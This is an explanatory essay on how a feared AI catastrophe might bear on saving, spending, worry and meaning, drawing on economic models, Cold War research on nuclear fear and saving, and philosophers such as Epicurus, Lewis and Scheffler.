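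*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reviews research in which correcting mistaken beliefs sometimes changed behaviour quickly. It also describes the economist Timur Kuran's argument that governments can collapse suddenly once people discover how many others privately oppose them. But Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, use a mathematical model to show that the speed of such changes depends on how strictly people in a society enforce social norms.

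### Do people misjudge what others think about AI?

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each. Participants consistently thought others were less positive about AI than they really were, and this made them less inclined to use it themselves. If the same is true of the wider public, people who like AI are the ones who underestimate how many others share their view.

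That doesn't tell us whether people also underestimate support for regulating AI, because someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still want strict rules for the company that made it. Recent polls have asked people what they want, but not what they think others want. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, and 8% preferred the opposite. The institute campaigns for such rules, but Quinnipiac found similar support in September.

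If Americans guess as badly about AI rules as they do about climate policy, many supporters of safety standards think they are in a minority when about four in five people agree with them. They would then underestimate their chances of success, although published figures could correct them. Fiske warns of the opposite mistake, overestimating support, which worried people are prone to make. Someone who tells a pollster they favor safety standards may not share a campaigner's sense of urgency, and a campaigner who counts on all 78% to turn up will be disappointed.

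## Does a possible catastrophe justify spending more now?

People who can do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe still have to decide how much of their money to save. They have less reason to save for a date they may not live to see, and economists have a standard rule for how much less.

### Spending with an uncertain lifetime

In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari worked out how people who don't know how long they will live should spread their spending over time. If the hazard rate of death is a constant $h$, their spending should grow each year at the rate

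$$\frac{r-d-h}{g}$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate on savings, though it was the discount rate in the earlier formulas. The person's steady impatience is represented by $d$, and $g$ measures how much they dislike uneven spending. Interest is a reason to delay spending, while impatience and the risk of dying are reasons to spend sooner. A high $g$ weakens all three effects, because the person would rather keep their spending even.

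The rule also fixes how much to spend at the start. Under this plan, spending is always the same share of wealth, so both grow at the same rate. Wealth grows at the interest rate minus the share spent, so the share must be

$$r-\frac{r-d-h}{g}$$

Suppose $r$ is 4%, $d$ is 1% and $g$ is 2. With no hazard, spending starts at 2.5% of wealth and grows by 1.5% a year. With a 5% hazard rate, it starts at 5% and shrinks by 1% a year. Someone with 400,000 would then spend 20,000 in the first year instead of 10,000. They would spend more than someone with the same wealth who expected no hazard for nearly 28 years, and less after that. At a 5% hazard rate, they have about a one in four chance of surviving that long.

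| Hazard rate per year | First-year spending, $g$ = 1 | First-year spending, $g$ = 2 | First-year spending, $g$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% of wealth | 2.5% | 3.25% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 6% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 11% | 7.5% | 5.75% |

So a serious threat can justify doubling one's spending, but not using up all one's savings. Even at a 10% hazard rate, the highest spender in the table uses up only about a ninth of their wealth in the first year.

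The rule assumes that the person has no heirs, no other income and no annuities. Heirs and annuities are normally the two reasons to keep saving despite the risk of dying, but neither holds for a catastrophe that kills everyone. The heirs would die too. An annuity pays an income for life, and the insurer can pay more than ordinary interest because it keeps the money of customers who die early. With a fair annuity, this extra return exactly cancels $h$ in the formula. That can't work if all the customers die on the same day, because nobody would be left to receive the extra money.

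### If the danger might pass

A constant hazard rate also means that the danger never ends. Many people who fear AI expect the outcome to be settled soon, which considerably changes the case for spending more now.

Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the next ten years, or a hazard rate of about 7% a year. If the danger lasts forever, the rule gives first-year spending of 6% of wealth. If it disappears after ten years, the figure is only 3.4%, because survivors will have long lives to pay for.

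A commenter on Annapurna's *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (2026), a question on the forum LessWrong, considers a more extreme case, someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years. The commenter argues that this person still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which their whole life lies ahead. The arithmetic supports this. With the same values as before, and no danger after the two years, that person should spend about 7.6% of their wealth over the two years, compared with 5.1% for someone who sees no danger. Interest would cover the spending, so they would end the two years with about as much money as they started with.

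### A threat to income works the other way

The rule applies only to harms that would end a person's future, while a threat to their income is a reason to save more.

Suppose the translator earns 100 a year this decade. Next decade she will earn 100 a year if she keeps her work and 40 if she loses it. The table shows how much she should save each year this decade. For simplicity, it ignores interest and impatience and sets $g$ to 2.

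| What she expects | Best saving per year |
|---|---|
| No threat | 0 |
| 40% chance of losing her work | 20 |
| 40% chance of dying before next decade | −13 (she spends old savings or borrows) |
| Both, independently | 10 |

The two threats are equally likely, but the threat to her income has the larger effect. She should stop saving altogether only if she thinks her chance of dying is above about 68%.

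Expecting a very good future is also a reason to spend more now. Elon Musk has predicted that within a decade or two AI will create such abundance that people won't need to save for retirement. The Bloomberg columnist Allison Schrager disputes this in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026). Savings would be useless after human extinction and nearly useless if everything were free, but they would matter in a future where machines do much of the work and people still need money to buy what the machines make. Someone who thinks such a future is likely should save more because of AI, even if they also fear extinction.

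### Savers and the bomb

Nuclear war provides the longest record of whether people save less when they fear a catastrophe. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), the economist Joel Slemrod first proposed that they do.

Slemrod measured the threat each year by the clock that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* prints. Its editors move the hands closer to midnight when they think nuclear war has become more likely. Between 1948 and 1979 the clock ranged from two to twelve minutes before midnight. After allowing for income, wealth and unemployment, Slemrod found that Americans' private saving rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower at two minutes than at twelve. This is a large difference, since the average saving rate over the period was 10.2%.

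An effect of this size is at least possible. In a simple model with a $g$ of 2, Slemrod calculated that a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of nuclear war within about 30 years would lower saving by 2 percentage points. Other reasonable assumptions gave falls of 0.4 to 6.2 points.

But the clock moved only eight times in those 32 years, so the data provide far fewer than 32 independent tests. Anything else that changed slowly between the 1950s and the 1970s could produce the same match. When Slemrod controlled for the age of the population, taxes on capital and defence spending, the effect remained for three of his four measures of the threat. The clock also reflects the opinion of a few editors, and nobody knows how closely the public's fears followed it. Slemrod wrote that the evidence did not decisively establish the effect. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added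 a measure based on press coverage, found the same pattern and repeated the caveat.

Slemrod's next study used Gallup polls that asked people in many countries to rate the chance of a world war within ten years from 0 to 10. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) compared the saving rates of 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984 with the share of people in each who put the chance at 50% or more. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, the saving rate was 4.1 points lower, after allowing for income growth, the age of the population and pensions. The published version (1990), with 19 countries, gives the same figure.

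That effect is too big to come only from the people who newly expect war. Suppose ten more people in every hundred come to expect a world war, and nobody else changes their mind. For national saving to fall by 4.1% of income, those ten would each have to cut their saving by 41% of their income, and few people save that much. Either general anxiety rises along with the share who expect war, or something else about anxious countries makes them save less.

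Other details also suggest caution:

- The estimate gives larger countries more weight. When every country counts equally, the effect falls by nearly half, to 2.2 points, and chance could explain it.
- Twenty countries are very few for a calculation with six explanatory factors.
- Swedes and the Dutch feared war about equally (30% and 33%), but their saving rates were 9.5% and 17.7%.
- Slemrod notes that people in different countries may have understood "world war" differently.

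The result did survive leaving out the United States, which had the most fear and one of the lowest saving rates.

The share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. If the cross-country estimate applied to changes over time, their saving rate should have risen by more than nine percentage points. Instead, American households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983.

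Surveys of individuals are better evidence, because they avoid comparing whole countries or decades. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving anything and had less ambitious saving plans. This held after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. But fearful people could differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. A general pessimist, for example, may both fear war and see little point in saving, without the fear causing the lack of saving.

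The political scientist Bruce Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, used polls as well as the clock to study national saving, and found that expecting nuclear war reduced it in much of the period from 1948 to 1993. An earlier study by Russett and Miles Lackey found a link among individual American savers, but no consistent link at the national level across several advanced countries.

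Fear of nuclear war probably made some people save a little less. The effect on individuals looks more believable than the effect on whole economies, but its size is unknown. Part of this effect may come from people like the "hedonists" in Fiske's review.

### People who stopped saving because of AI

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hasn't paid into the retirement account from his years at Google for a decade. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

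Whether that choice follows from his belief depends on how long he expects the danger to last. Take a 35-year-old with no savings or pension, who expects to earn a steady salary for 30 years and then be retired for 25. If she faces no threat, then with the interest rate and impatience used above, she should spend about 58% of her salary in the first year and save the rest. She should save this much because she has no pension and her savings earn 4% above inflation. If she believes there is a 50% chance of extinction over the next decade and no risk after that, she should spend 78%. She should spend her whole salary only if the danger continues at the same rate forever, and even then she should start saving after about five years.

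*他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese reprint of a *Business Insider* report by Rob Price, describes several other AI workers who have stopped saving for retirement or plan to spend what they have. One of them, Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development, told Price that he has less money each year. A researcher whom Price calls Henry thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten all of humanity within a few years. He gives a third of his income to AI safety organisations and is building a shelter against engineered diseases. He expects the shelter to cost less than $10,000, including three years' food.

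Henry spends his money on things the spending rule leaves out, since a donation might make the catastrophe less likely and a shelter might help him survive it. Slemrod mentions bomb shelters as a similar response to the threat of nuclear war, along with retiring earlier.

Nobody has counted how many people have stopped saving because of AI. Reporters look for striking cases, and these may not be typical even of AI researchers. The essay *You can't really bet on doom* points out that giving up on a pension is a poor signal of what someone expects, because some people care much less about the future than others or are bad at saving. The first two replies to Annapurna's question were both against saving less, and one commenter was trying to be more careful with money because strange times might be coming.

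### Workers who fear for their jobs

Ordinary workers are more likely to worry about their pay than about extinction, so they should save more. The evidence so far is mixed.

A survey in Luxembourg fits the theory. Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi found in *Threats of AI?* that workers who saw a greater risk from AI and other new technology paid more into voluntary pensions. The effect came mainly from people in less stable jobs. The study's statistical method is designed to separate the effect of the worry from other differences between workers, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

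More American workers seem to expect to save less. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (2026) uses a national survey of about 1,300 household heads. Among employed people, the percentage who expected to save a smaller share of their earnings in the next year rose from 11% in December 2024 to 21% in December 2025. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than otherwise similar workers who didn't.

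This need not mean they were careless. Someone who expects to lose their job next spring will expect to save less next year because they will be living on their savings. Many workers were also short of money for other reasons, and people can see a good reason to save without having money to spare. In 2025, 35% of those who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could afford as much. Workers who were worried about both their jobs and what they could afford were the most likely to expect to save less.

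*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022) tested how people respond to new information about their risk. An online survey asked 4,284 American workers and job-seekers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Golin and Rauh then told some of them the average risk that workers in their occupation had given in an earlier survey. People who learned of a higher risk than they had guessed became more willing to join a union and wanted higher taxes and benefits, but their plans to retrain didn't change. Golin and Rauh mention saving as another way for workers to protect themselves but didn't ask about it.

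### What interest rates can reveal

If enough people wanted to spend now instead of saving, borrowers would have to offer them more interest. Rearranging the spending rule shows how much more:

$$r=d+h+g\times\text{growth of spending}$$

With $d$ at 1%, $g$ at 2 and spending growing by 1.5% a year, the interest rate is 4% when there is no hazard. If everyone came to believe the hazard rate was 5%, the interest rate would have to rise to 9%. Expecting AI to make everyone rich also raises the interest rate, because people who expect to be much richer later see little reason to save now.

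In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this reasoning to ask what investors believe. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They argued that either investors thought powerful AI was a long way off, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

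Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, measured how US government bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields should have risen if the releases had made investors fear extinction or expect enormous growth, but they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In the simplest version of their model, an average release led investors to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of either "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.13 percentage points, to expect slower growth in spending, or both.

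Bond prices can't show which of these changed. The model treats doom and bliss identically because money has no further use after either. Other news could also have moved yields, though it would have had to arrive repeatedly around release dates. These releases came well before the warnings of autumn 2026, so the yield changes don't show what investors think now. They do show that in those two years, bond investors as a group did not respond to better AI the way people would if they were growing more afraid of dying from it.

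### Does a greater threat weaken the case for preventing it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that if a likely catastrophe is a reason to care less about the future, it is also a reason to care less about preventing the catastrophe.

In their model, each person faces a yearly chance $m$ of dying from ordinary causes and a yearly chance $M$ of dying in an event that wipes out humanity. A selfish person gives next year's wellbeing the weight

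$$(1-M)(1-m)$$

With $m$ at 1% and $M$ at 5%, this weight is 0.94, and it makes no difference to them which risk kills them. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a population of constant size, gives next year the weight $1-M$, or 0.95. Their own risk of death, $m$, drops out because their children would still be there to enjoy the future. But extinction would kill the children too, so $M$ stays in the calculation however much they care about their family.

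People who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction should therefore become more impatient, and so invest less in anything whose benefits come later. Growiec and Prettner argue that this includes preventing extinction, so a greater threat weakens the incentive to avert it. Their one exception is when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk.

That exception is much larger than it sounds. Suppose each year of life is worth 1, and the person discounts later years at a steady rate $d$. With a hazard rate $h$, the whole of the future is then worth

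$$\frac{1}{d+h}$$

With $d$ at 1%, the table shows the value of the future in years and how much a permanent reduction in the hazard rate would add to it.

| Hazard rate per year | Value of the future | Gain from lowering the rate by 0.1 points | Gain from halving it | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 2.6 | 16.7 | 50 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 0.28 | 11.9 | 83 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 0.08 | 7.6 | 91 |
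| 20% | 4.8 | 0.02 | 4.3 | 95 |

Growiec and Prettner are right about small, fixed improvements. Lowering the hazard rate by a tenth of a percentage point is worth more than 100 times as much when the rate is 1% as when it is 20%. But halving a 20% hazard rate nearly doubles the value of the future, and removing the danger entirely is worth more when the danger is greater. The paradox therefore depends on the kind of prevention available. Greater total danger reduces the value of making one of many possible accidents slightly less likely, but not the value of stopping the main cause.

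The paradox is strongest for a smaller danger alongside a larger one. Removing a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war adds 50 years if it is the only threat. If AI also poses a 20% yearly risk, removing the nuclear risk adds about a fifth of a year. Elga and colleagues' rule for dividing a budget between dangers is based on the same point.

Pricing the risk gives a very different impression from the paradox. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the yearly output per head of the United States. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes this calculation and compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If the 1% risk from AI is spread over two decades, spending 5% of output a year could be justified,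 depending on how much it reduces the risk. In the published chapter, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if people care nothing for future generations.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. As a risk grows, people would pay more to remove it (Jones) but value the future less while it remains (Growiec and Prettner). Someone who expects to die soon also has less use for savings, and so gives up little by spending them on survival.

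The discount rate hardly matters to a private person's decision about prevention, because one person's effort barely changes the hazard rate, whether that rate starts high or low. The paradox is more relevant to governments, which can change the hazard rate a lot and whose voters may be impatient. At least some individuals are clear exceptions. Soares, for example, has stopped saving for his old age because he expects the catastrophe, and says he does everything he can to stop it.

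## Can "enjoy life now" be defended when the odds are unknown?

People who expect a catastrophe they can't date often conclude that they should enjoy life while it lasts. That advice can mean at least four things:

- Spend more now and keep less for later.
- Worry less.
- Value present goods, such as friendship and music, for themselves.
- Do nothing about the threat.

A person can accept any of these and reject the rest. Fiske cites a nuclear-era survey by Hamilton and colleagues in which the hedonists, who had decided to enjoy the present, still worried moderately and said the threat affected them a great deal. The people Hamilton called altruistic fatalists, who thought they should work for the good of humanity while they waited for a war they couldn't prevent, reported little anxiety.

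### Spending more

Economists' spending rule needs a hazard rate, and nobody has a reliable one for nuclear war or AI, but decision theorists have rules that work without probabilities. The table gives invented scores for how well three ways of handling money would turn out. "Catastrophe" here means an event that kills the person before they need their savings.

| Choice | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
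|---|---|---|
| Spend everything now | 10 | 2 |
| Save as usual | 6 | 10 |
| Spend some, save some | 8 | 8 |

Maximin, the most cautious rule, picks the choice whose worst result is best. The worst results are 2 for spending, 6 for saving and 8 for the mixture, so maximin picks the mixture.

Minimax regret compares each result with the best one available in the same future. Someone who spends everything and survives is 8 points short of that best result. A saver who dies early is 4 points short, and someone who chooses the mixture is 2 points short either way. The mixture wins again because its largest shortfall is the smallest.

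Someone willing to assign a probability $p$ to catastrophe can compare average scores instead. Spending everything averages $2+8p$, saving averages $10-4p$, and the mixture always scores 8. Saving is therefore best when $p$ is below 50%, the mixture between 50% and 75%, and spending everything above 75%.

These thresholds look too low. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, a 35-year-old has a 79% chance of meeting the catastrophe before 65, so according to the table she should spend everything. Under the spending rule, with the values used earlier, she should spend 5% of her wealth in the first year. The table overstates how much she should spend because it allows only one decision for the whole 30 years, when she can decide again every year.

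### How far the answer depends on the scores

The mixture does well because it scores 8 if nothing happens. That is higher than 6, the midpoint between 2 and 10, because the first part of anyone's savings matters most. Going from no pension to a modest one changes a person's old age more than going from a modest one to a generous one. If every pound saved were equally useful, the mixture would score 6, and both cautious rules would rank it level with saving. It would never be the only option with the highest average, whatever the probability.

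Suppose a generous state pension raises the score for spending everything and surviving from 2 to 6. Both cautious rules still favour the mixture, but anyone going by averages should now save if the chance of dying is below 50% and spend everything if it is higher.

The score of 10 for spending everything before a catastrophe is also doubtful. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks human-level AI will very likely destroy everything of value if developers build it reasonably soon. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he nevertheless tells readers not to live as if there were no tomorrow. He thinks the fun lasts a day, a month or perhaps a year before it feels empty and they dread the future, though he allows that people differ. If he is right and the true score is below 8, the mixture beats spending everything at any probability of catastrophe.

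Minimax regret also has a well-known flaw. An offer the person refuses can change what the rule recommends they do with their own money, which seems absurd. Suppose a lender offers a huge loan that would score 18 if the catastrophe came and 0 if it didn't. The rule rejects the loan because it could leave the person 10 points short. But the loan raises the best available score in a catastrophe to 18, so the mixture could now fall 10 points short, while spending everything could fall only 8 short. The rule therefore recommends spending everything. Maximin doesn't have this problem, but it ignores everything except each choice's worst result.

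Few people are completely ignorant of the odds. Someone might be unable to name a figure but feel sure that the chance is between 20% and 60%. Over that range, the mixture's average score is up to 1.2 points below saving's, while saving's is at most 0.4 below the mixture's. Minimax regret applied to these averages now favours saving, but maximin still favours the mixture. If the person is sure the chance is below 50%, both rules favour saving.

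### Choices that can be undone

The scores don't reflect that someone who has saved can still decide to spend the money, while someone who has spent it can't get it back.

Suppose a useful warning gives a person time to spend whatever they have left, which raises their score in a catastrophe to 9 whether they had saved as usual or chosen the mixture. The table shows which choice has the highest average score at each probability of catastrophe.

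| Chance of a useful warning | Saving is best | The mixture is best | Spending everything is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 50% | 50–75% | Above 75% |
| 50% | Below 67% | 67–80% | Above 80% |
| Certain | Below 89% | Never | Above 89% |

The more a person expects to learn before it is too late, the stronger the case for saving, because savings let them change course. This flexibility is most useful to people who don't know the odds. Someone who was certain of the odds, and certain that no further news would come, would gain nothing from it.

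The amount of warning to expect depends on the threat. A nuclear attack might come with half an hour's warning. An AI takeover might come with none, or it might follow several years of increasingly alarming evidence.

Mowshowitz advises people to keep paying into a retirement account, partly because in the United States they can empty it early in about a week, with a 10% penalty plus tax. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage, because the borrower may still be alive when a loan comes due in 2033. But he recommends bringing some pleasures forward, such as the things a person most wants to do before they die.

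Some of his readers have gone a little further and chosen something like the mixture. One 34-year-old with healthy savings has decided to save less and stop postponing things he wants to do. Another eats out more and has a slightly nicer flat, and accepts that he may have to work longer if the world is still normal in 2050.

Other people who expect a short future have hardly changed their plans. *Personal AI Planning* was written by someone who thinks serious changes are possible within two to five years but still saves for retirement and books dance performances more than a year ahead. In *Mourning a life without AI*, Jurkovic describes looking at his only pair of winter boots and thinking he would probably never buy another. That plan is safe to base on a doubtful forecast, because he can still buy boots if he is wrong.

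Having children is much harder to postpone or undo. Mowshowitz thinks people should still have them, because a child's life is worth living even if the world then ends. One reader replied that he won't, because he doesn't want his children to die early, and another fears futures worse than death. No rule for handling unknown odds can settle this disagreement, because it is about how good a short life is. But people who wait for better evidence may wait too long to have children.

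Readers have also criticised the post. One complains that it confuses an early arrival of powerful AI with a disaster, which is a fair criticism because someone who expects AI to transform the economy without killing people may need more savings. Another says it is out of date because it treats a stall in AI progress as quite plausible. Mowshowitz has since written that he no longer endorses quite everything in it, though he still stands by its main message. A third reader asked for a source for its claim that the RAND Corporation's nuclear planners didn't save for retirement, having searched and found nothing, so the story is best treated as a legend.

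### Worrying less

The Greek philosopher Epicurus made the classic argument for calm in his *Letter to Menoeceus*. He argued that good and bad things can happen only to someone who is aware, and death ends all awareness, so death is "nothing to us". He thought it foolish to suffer now over something that won't hurt when it comes.

The argument that death does not harm the dead applies only to being dead, not to harms people live through. It gives no comfort to a translator who expects to lose her work or to someone who fears dying slowly of radiation sickness. Philosophers such as Thomas Nagel also reply that death can be bad for people because of what it takes from them, even if they never feel the loss. And if death did not harm the dead, a war that killed everyone instantly would harm nobody, which few people can believe.

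Part of the argument still holds despite these objections. Dread makes life worse now, and it makes a person safer only if it leads them to act.

Epicurus also gives little support to anyone who wants to spend everything. In the same letter, he defines the pleasure he recommends as freedom from pain and anxiety, and he says that plain food gives as much pleasure as a feast once hunger is gone. He tells his reader neither to count on the future nor to despair of it, which is sensible advice for anyone facing a threat with no known date.

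C. S. Lewis gave similar advice about nuclear weapons in *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948). If an atomic bomb is coming, he wrote, people should be "doing sensible and human things" when it arrives, such as working, teaching, bathing the children or playing tennis. He reminded his readers that they were all going to die anyway, many of them unpleasantly, and that the bomb had merely added one more way to die early.

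How much comfort Lewis's argument gives people depends on how likely the bomb is to kill them. A 35-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying in the next year. Adding a 1% annual risk of dying in a nuclear war would make that year about six times as dangerous, so the bomb would be much more than one extra risk among many. But Lewis was right that being frightened doesn't reduce the risk.

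Worry might still be useful if it makes people act, and the studies Fiske reviews offer some evidence that it does. The people Hamilton called disarmists thought and worried about nuclear war the most, and some studies found that antinuclear activists felt more worry and anger, and less hopelessness, than other people. But the survivalists reported little worry, so people can prepare without it. Activism may have caused the worry, since campaigners spend time thinking about bombs.

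The broadcast of the television film *The Day After* comes closest to showing what happens when people suddenly become more frightened. Afterwards, both viewers and non-viewers felt more hopeless about nuclear war and less keen to survive one. Some viewers also worried more, and the emotional effect lasted at least two weeks. No wave of protest followed, probably because the film frightened people without giving them anything to do.

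One study found that people with more nuclear anxiety had lower self-esteem, felt less supported by others and differed in their drug use. The anxiety might have caused these problems, or people with such problems might have been more likely to become anxious about the bomb.

All this evidence is from the 1970s and 1980s, and much of it is from small or unpublished studies. It suggests that worry helps when a person has a decision to make and can act on it, and otherwise mostly makes them miserable. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that someone who burns out will be no use if they later get a real chance to help. He thinks shutting the danger out of one's mind wastes opportunities but is still better than many of the ways people overreact.

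People who treat AI as an emergency are especially likely to wear themselves out. *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* describes people who put parts of their normal lives on hold because they saw AI risk that way. Putting life on hold makes sense in a fire, which is over in hours, but a threat with no known date can last for decades, and nobody can go without sleep or friends for that long.

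### Do present goods keep their value if humanity ends?

"Enjoy life now" assumes that there will still be something to enjoy. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Scheffler (2012) argues that there might be much less to enjoy than people suppose.

Samuel Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He thinks most people would be horrified and would no longer find many of their activities worth doing. A cancer researcher would have little reason to continue, since a cure may take decades to find and would then benefit people for only a short time. Campaigning for better laws, keeping up a tradition or having children would also lose much of its point.

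Part of the horror is that everyone they love would die early. Scheffler removes the early deaths in a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for 25 years. Every living person can expect a normal lifespan, but nobody will come after them. James imagines them becoming so apathetic that even sex, books and good food lose their appeal. Scheffler finds this plausible, though he doesn't insist on the details.

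He concludes that people are less selfish than we might expect. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and no government treats this as an emergency. But people would see it as a catastrophe if nobody new were going to be born. In some ways, then, the existence of strangers who haven't been born yet matters more to us than our own survival.

Scheffler argues that reliable robot carers wouldn't make people calm about the end of humanity, so their distress wouldn't just be a fear of growing old with nobody to look after them. That seems right, although the argument rests on guesses about how people would feel.

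He thinks that even in his bleakest case, people would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would remain important and might even matter more. Games are harder to judge. Winning at Monopoly never mattered outside the game, so the end of humanity can't make it pointless, but people may enjoy playing partly as a rest from things that do matter.

### What the critics say

A change in how people feel doesn't prove that anything has lost its value. Scheffler accepts this, but tries to show that people take the value of their activities to depend on humanity actually having a future. Suppose a drug could make the last generation falsely believe that humanity would continue. Their work would feel worthwhile again, but he thinks people offered the drug beforehand would regard that feeling as a mistake.

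In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman accepts that the cancer researcher loses something, but doubts that every activity depends on the future in this way. He imagines a sculptor, Alice, carving a block of ice for a one-night show. The sculpture will melt by dawn, nobody will photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, she learns that no more children will be born. The same people will enjoy the sculpture just as much as she expected, so it would be odd for her to decide it was worth less.

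Timmerman adds that most people's work and hobbies are mainly for the benefit of people who are already alive. Those who lost a project aimed at the distant future would be right to mourn, but they could replace it with one that helps the living, so their lives need not be any less meaningful. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, also doubted that people would stop enjoying what they value for its own sake. Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive both of Scheffler's scenarios.

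Timmerman's example is convincing for a dinner, a concert or a nurse's shift. Most lives also include science, institutions or other things that people build for those who come later, and Scheffler's account remains convincing for these.

Both also discuss a certain end, while a threat with no known date is only likely. If the world has a 5% chance of ending each year, there is a 36% chance it will last 20 years and benefit from a cancer researcher's work. Her work loses much of its expected value but far from all of it, and a dinner with friends tonight loses none. A person facing such a threat therefore has a reason to spend more time on present goods, in proportion to the danger.

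Americans who lived through the Cold War also seem to have escaped the despair in James's novel. This doesn't refute Scheffler, because they seldom thought about nuclear war, and the odds they gave it still left them a good chance of a future.

### Doesn't everything end anyway?

Lewis used the distant future to make the bomb seem less important. He wrote that physics implies the Sun and stars will run down, so all human effort will come to nothing with or without nuclear war. If nature is all there is, he argued, people could kill themselves, have as good a time as possible, or defy the universe by living according to human values. He thought defiance was much the best of the three but none of them really worked, and concluded that people must belong to something beyond nature.

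C. S. Lewis argued against just having a good time because there would be "so very little left to grab". He thought that someone who kept remembering that love and music were only movements of atoms could get no serious pleasure from them. But knowing how a pleasure comes about doesn't usually spoil it. People who know the chemistry of bread can still enjoy eating it. A reader of an online copy of his essay objected that calling something "just" atoms doesn't make it worthless.

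The same reader pointed out that it matters considerably whether humanity ends soon or thousands or millions of times later. Scheffler makes a related point with a scene from the film *Annie Hall*, in which a nine-year-old refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The joke works because the end is billions of years away. If it were due soon after the boy's death, he might have a point. People seem to need humanity to last long after them, but not forever. Scheffler admits that he can't give a real reason for this, and suspects that people don't know how to think about billions of years.

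The fact that everything ends eventually is therefore no reason to dismiss extinction. Someone who says a dinner matters even though it will be over by midnight can't also say that another million years of human life wouldn't matter because they too would end.

### Doing nothing about the threat

None of the arguments for spending, calm or present pleasures implies that a person should do nothing about the danger, though Lewis's advice to play tennis is sometimes read that way. *Raising children on the eve of AI* quotes the advice with approval but adds that it doesn't do justice to trying hard to prevent everyone's destruction. Lewis himself didn't recommend giving up. He thought that people who cared about something more than survival were the most likely to preserve civilisation.

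Scheffler's argument also gives even fairly selfish people a reason to care about prevention. If much of what they value depends on others living after them, they would lose more from human extinction than from their own death. This could matter a great deal to someone who loves their work or a tradition. But this reason doesn't make one person's effort more likely to succeed, and that chance is usually tiny.

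Mowshowitz thinks most people who go to work in AI to make it safer end up making it more powerful, so he warns those who want to help to watch for signs that they are fooling themselves. One reader complained that his post says too little about how to contribute to AI safety. Another argued that slowing AI down is harmful because 150,000 people die every day and a safe AI might save many of them, though this reader agreed that an unsafe AI would kill everybody. People who disagree this much can't all be helping, which is a reason to choose carefully before acting.

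A person who can find nothing useful to do about the threat can still help others, as the altruistic fatalists decided to. The danger makes some kinds of help less valuable, but only gradually. If the world faces a 5% annual risk of ending, saving a child who would live another 60 years without that risk gives the child about 19 more years on average. Help that works immediately keeps its full value. Scheffler thinks relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever even to the last generation, so people who could provide it would have as much reason to do so as people do today.

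A person can therefore bring some holidays forward, stop reading about missiles in bed and spend more evenings with friends without neglecting anyone. But being unable to stop a war doesn't excuse ignoring a sick neighbour. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* argues for carrying on as normal because an ordinary life is enough, and describes weekends spent on dinners and hangovers with housemates. Those weekends are reasonable whatever the odds, as long as nobody was relying on the author for something else.

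## What kinds of warning about AI change what people think or do?

A threat may be easier to put off when people don't know when it will arrive. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether giving a date makes people take the threat more seriously. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to be told that experts expected "transformative AI" to eliminate jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to get no forecast.

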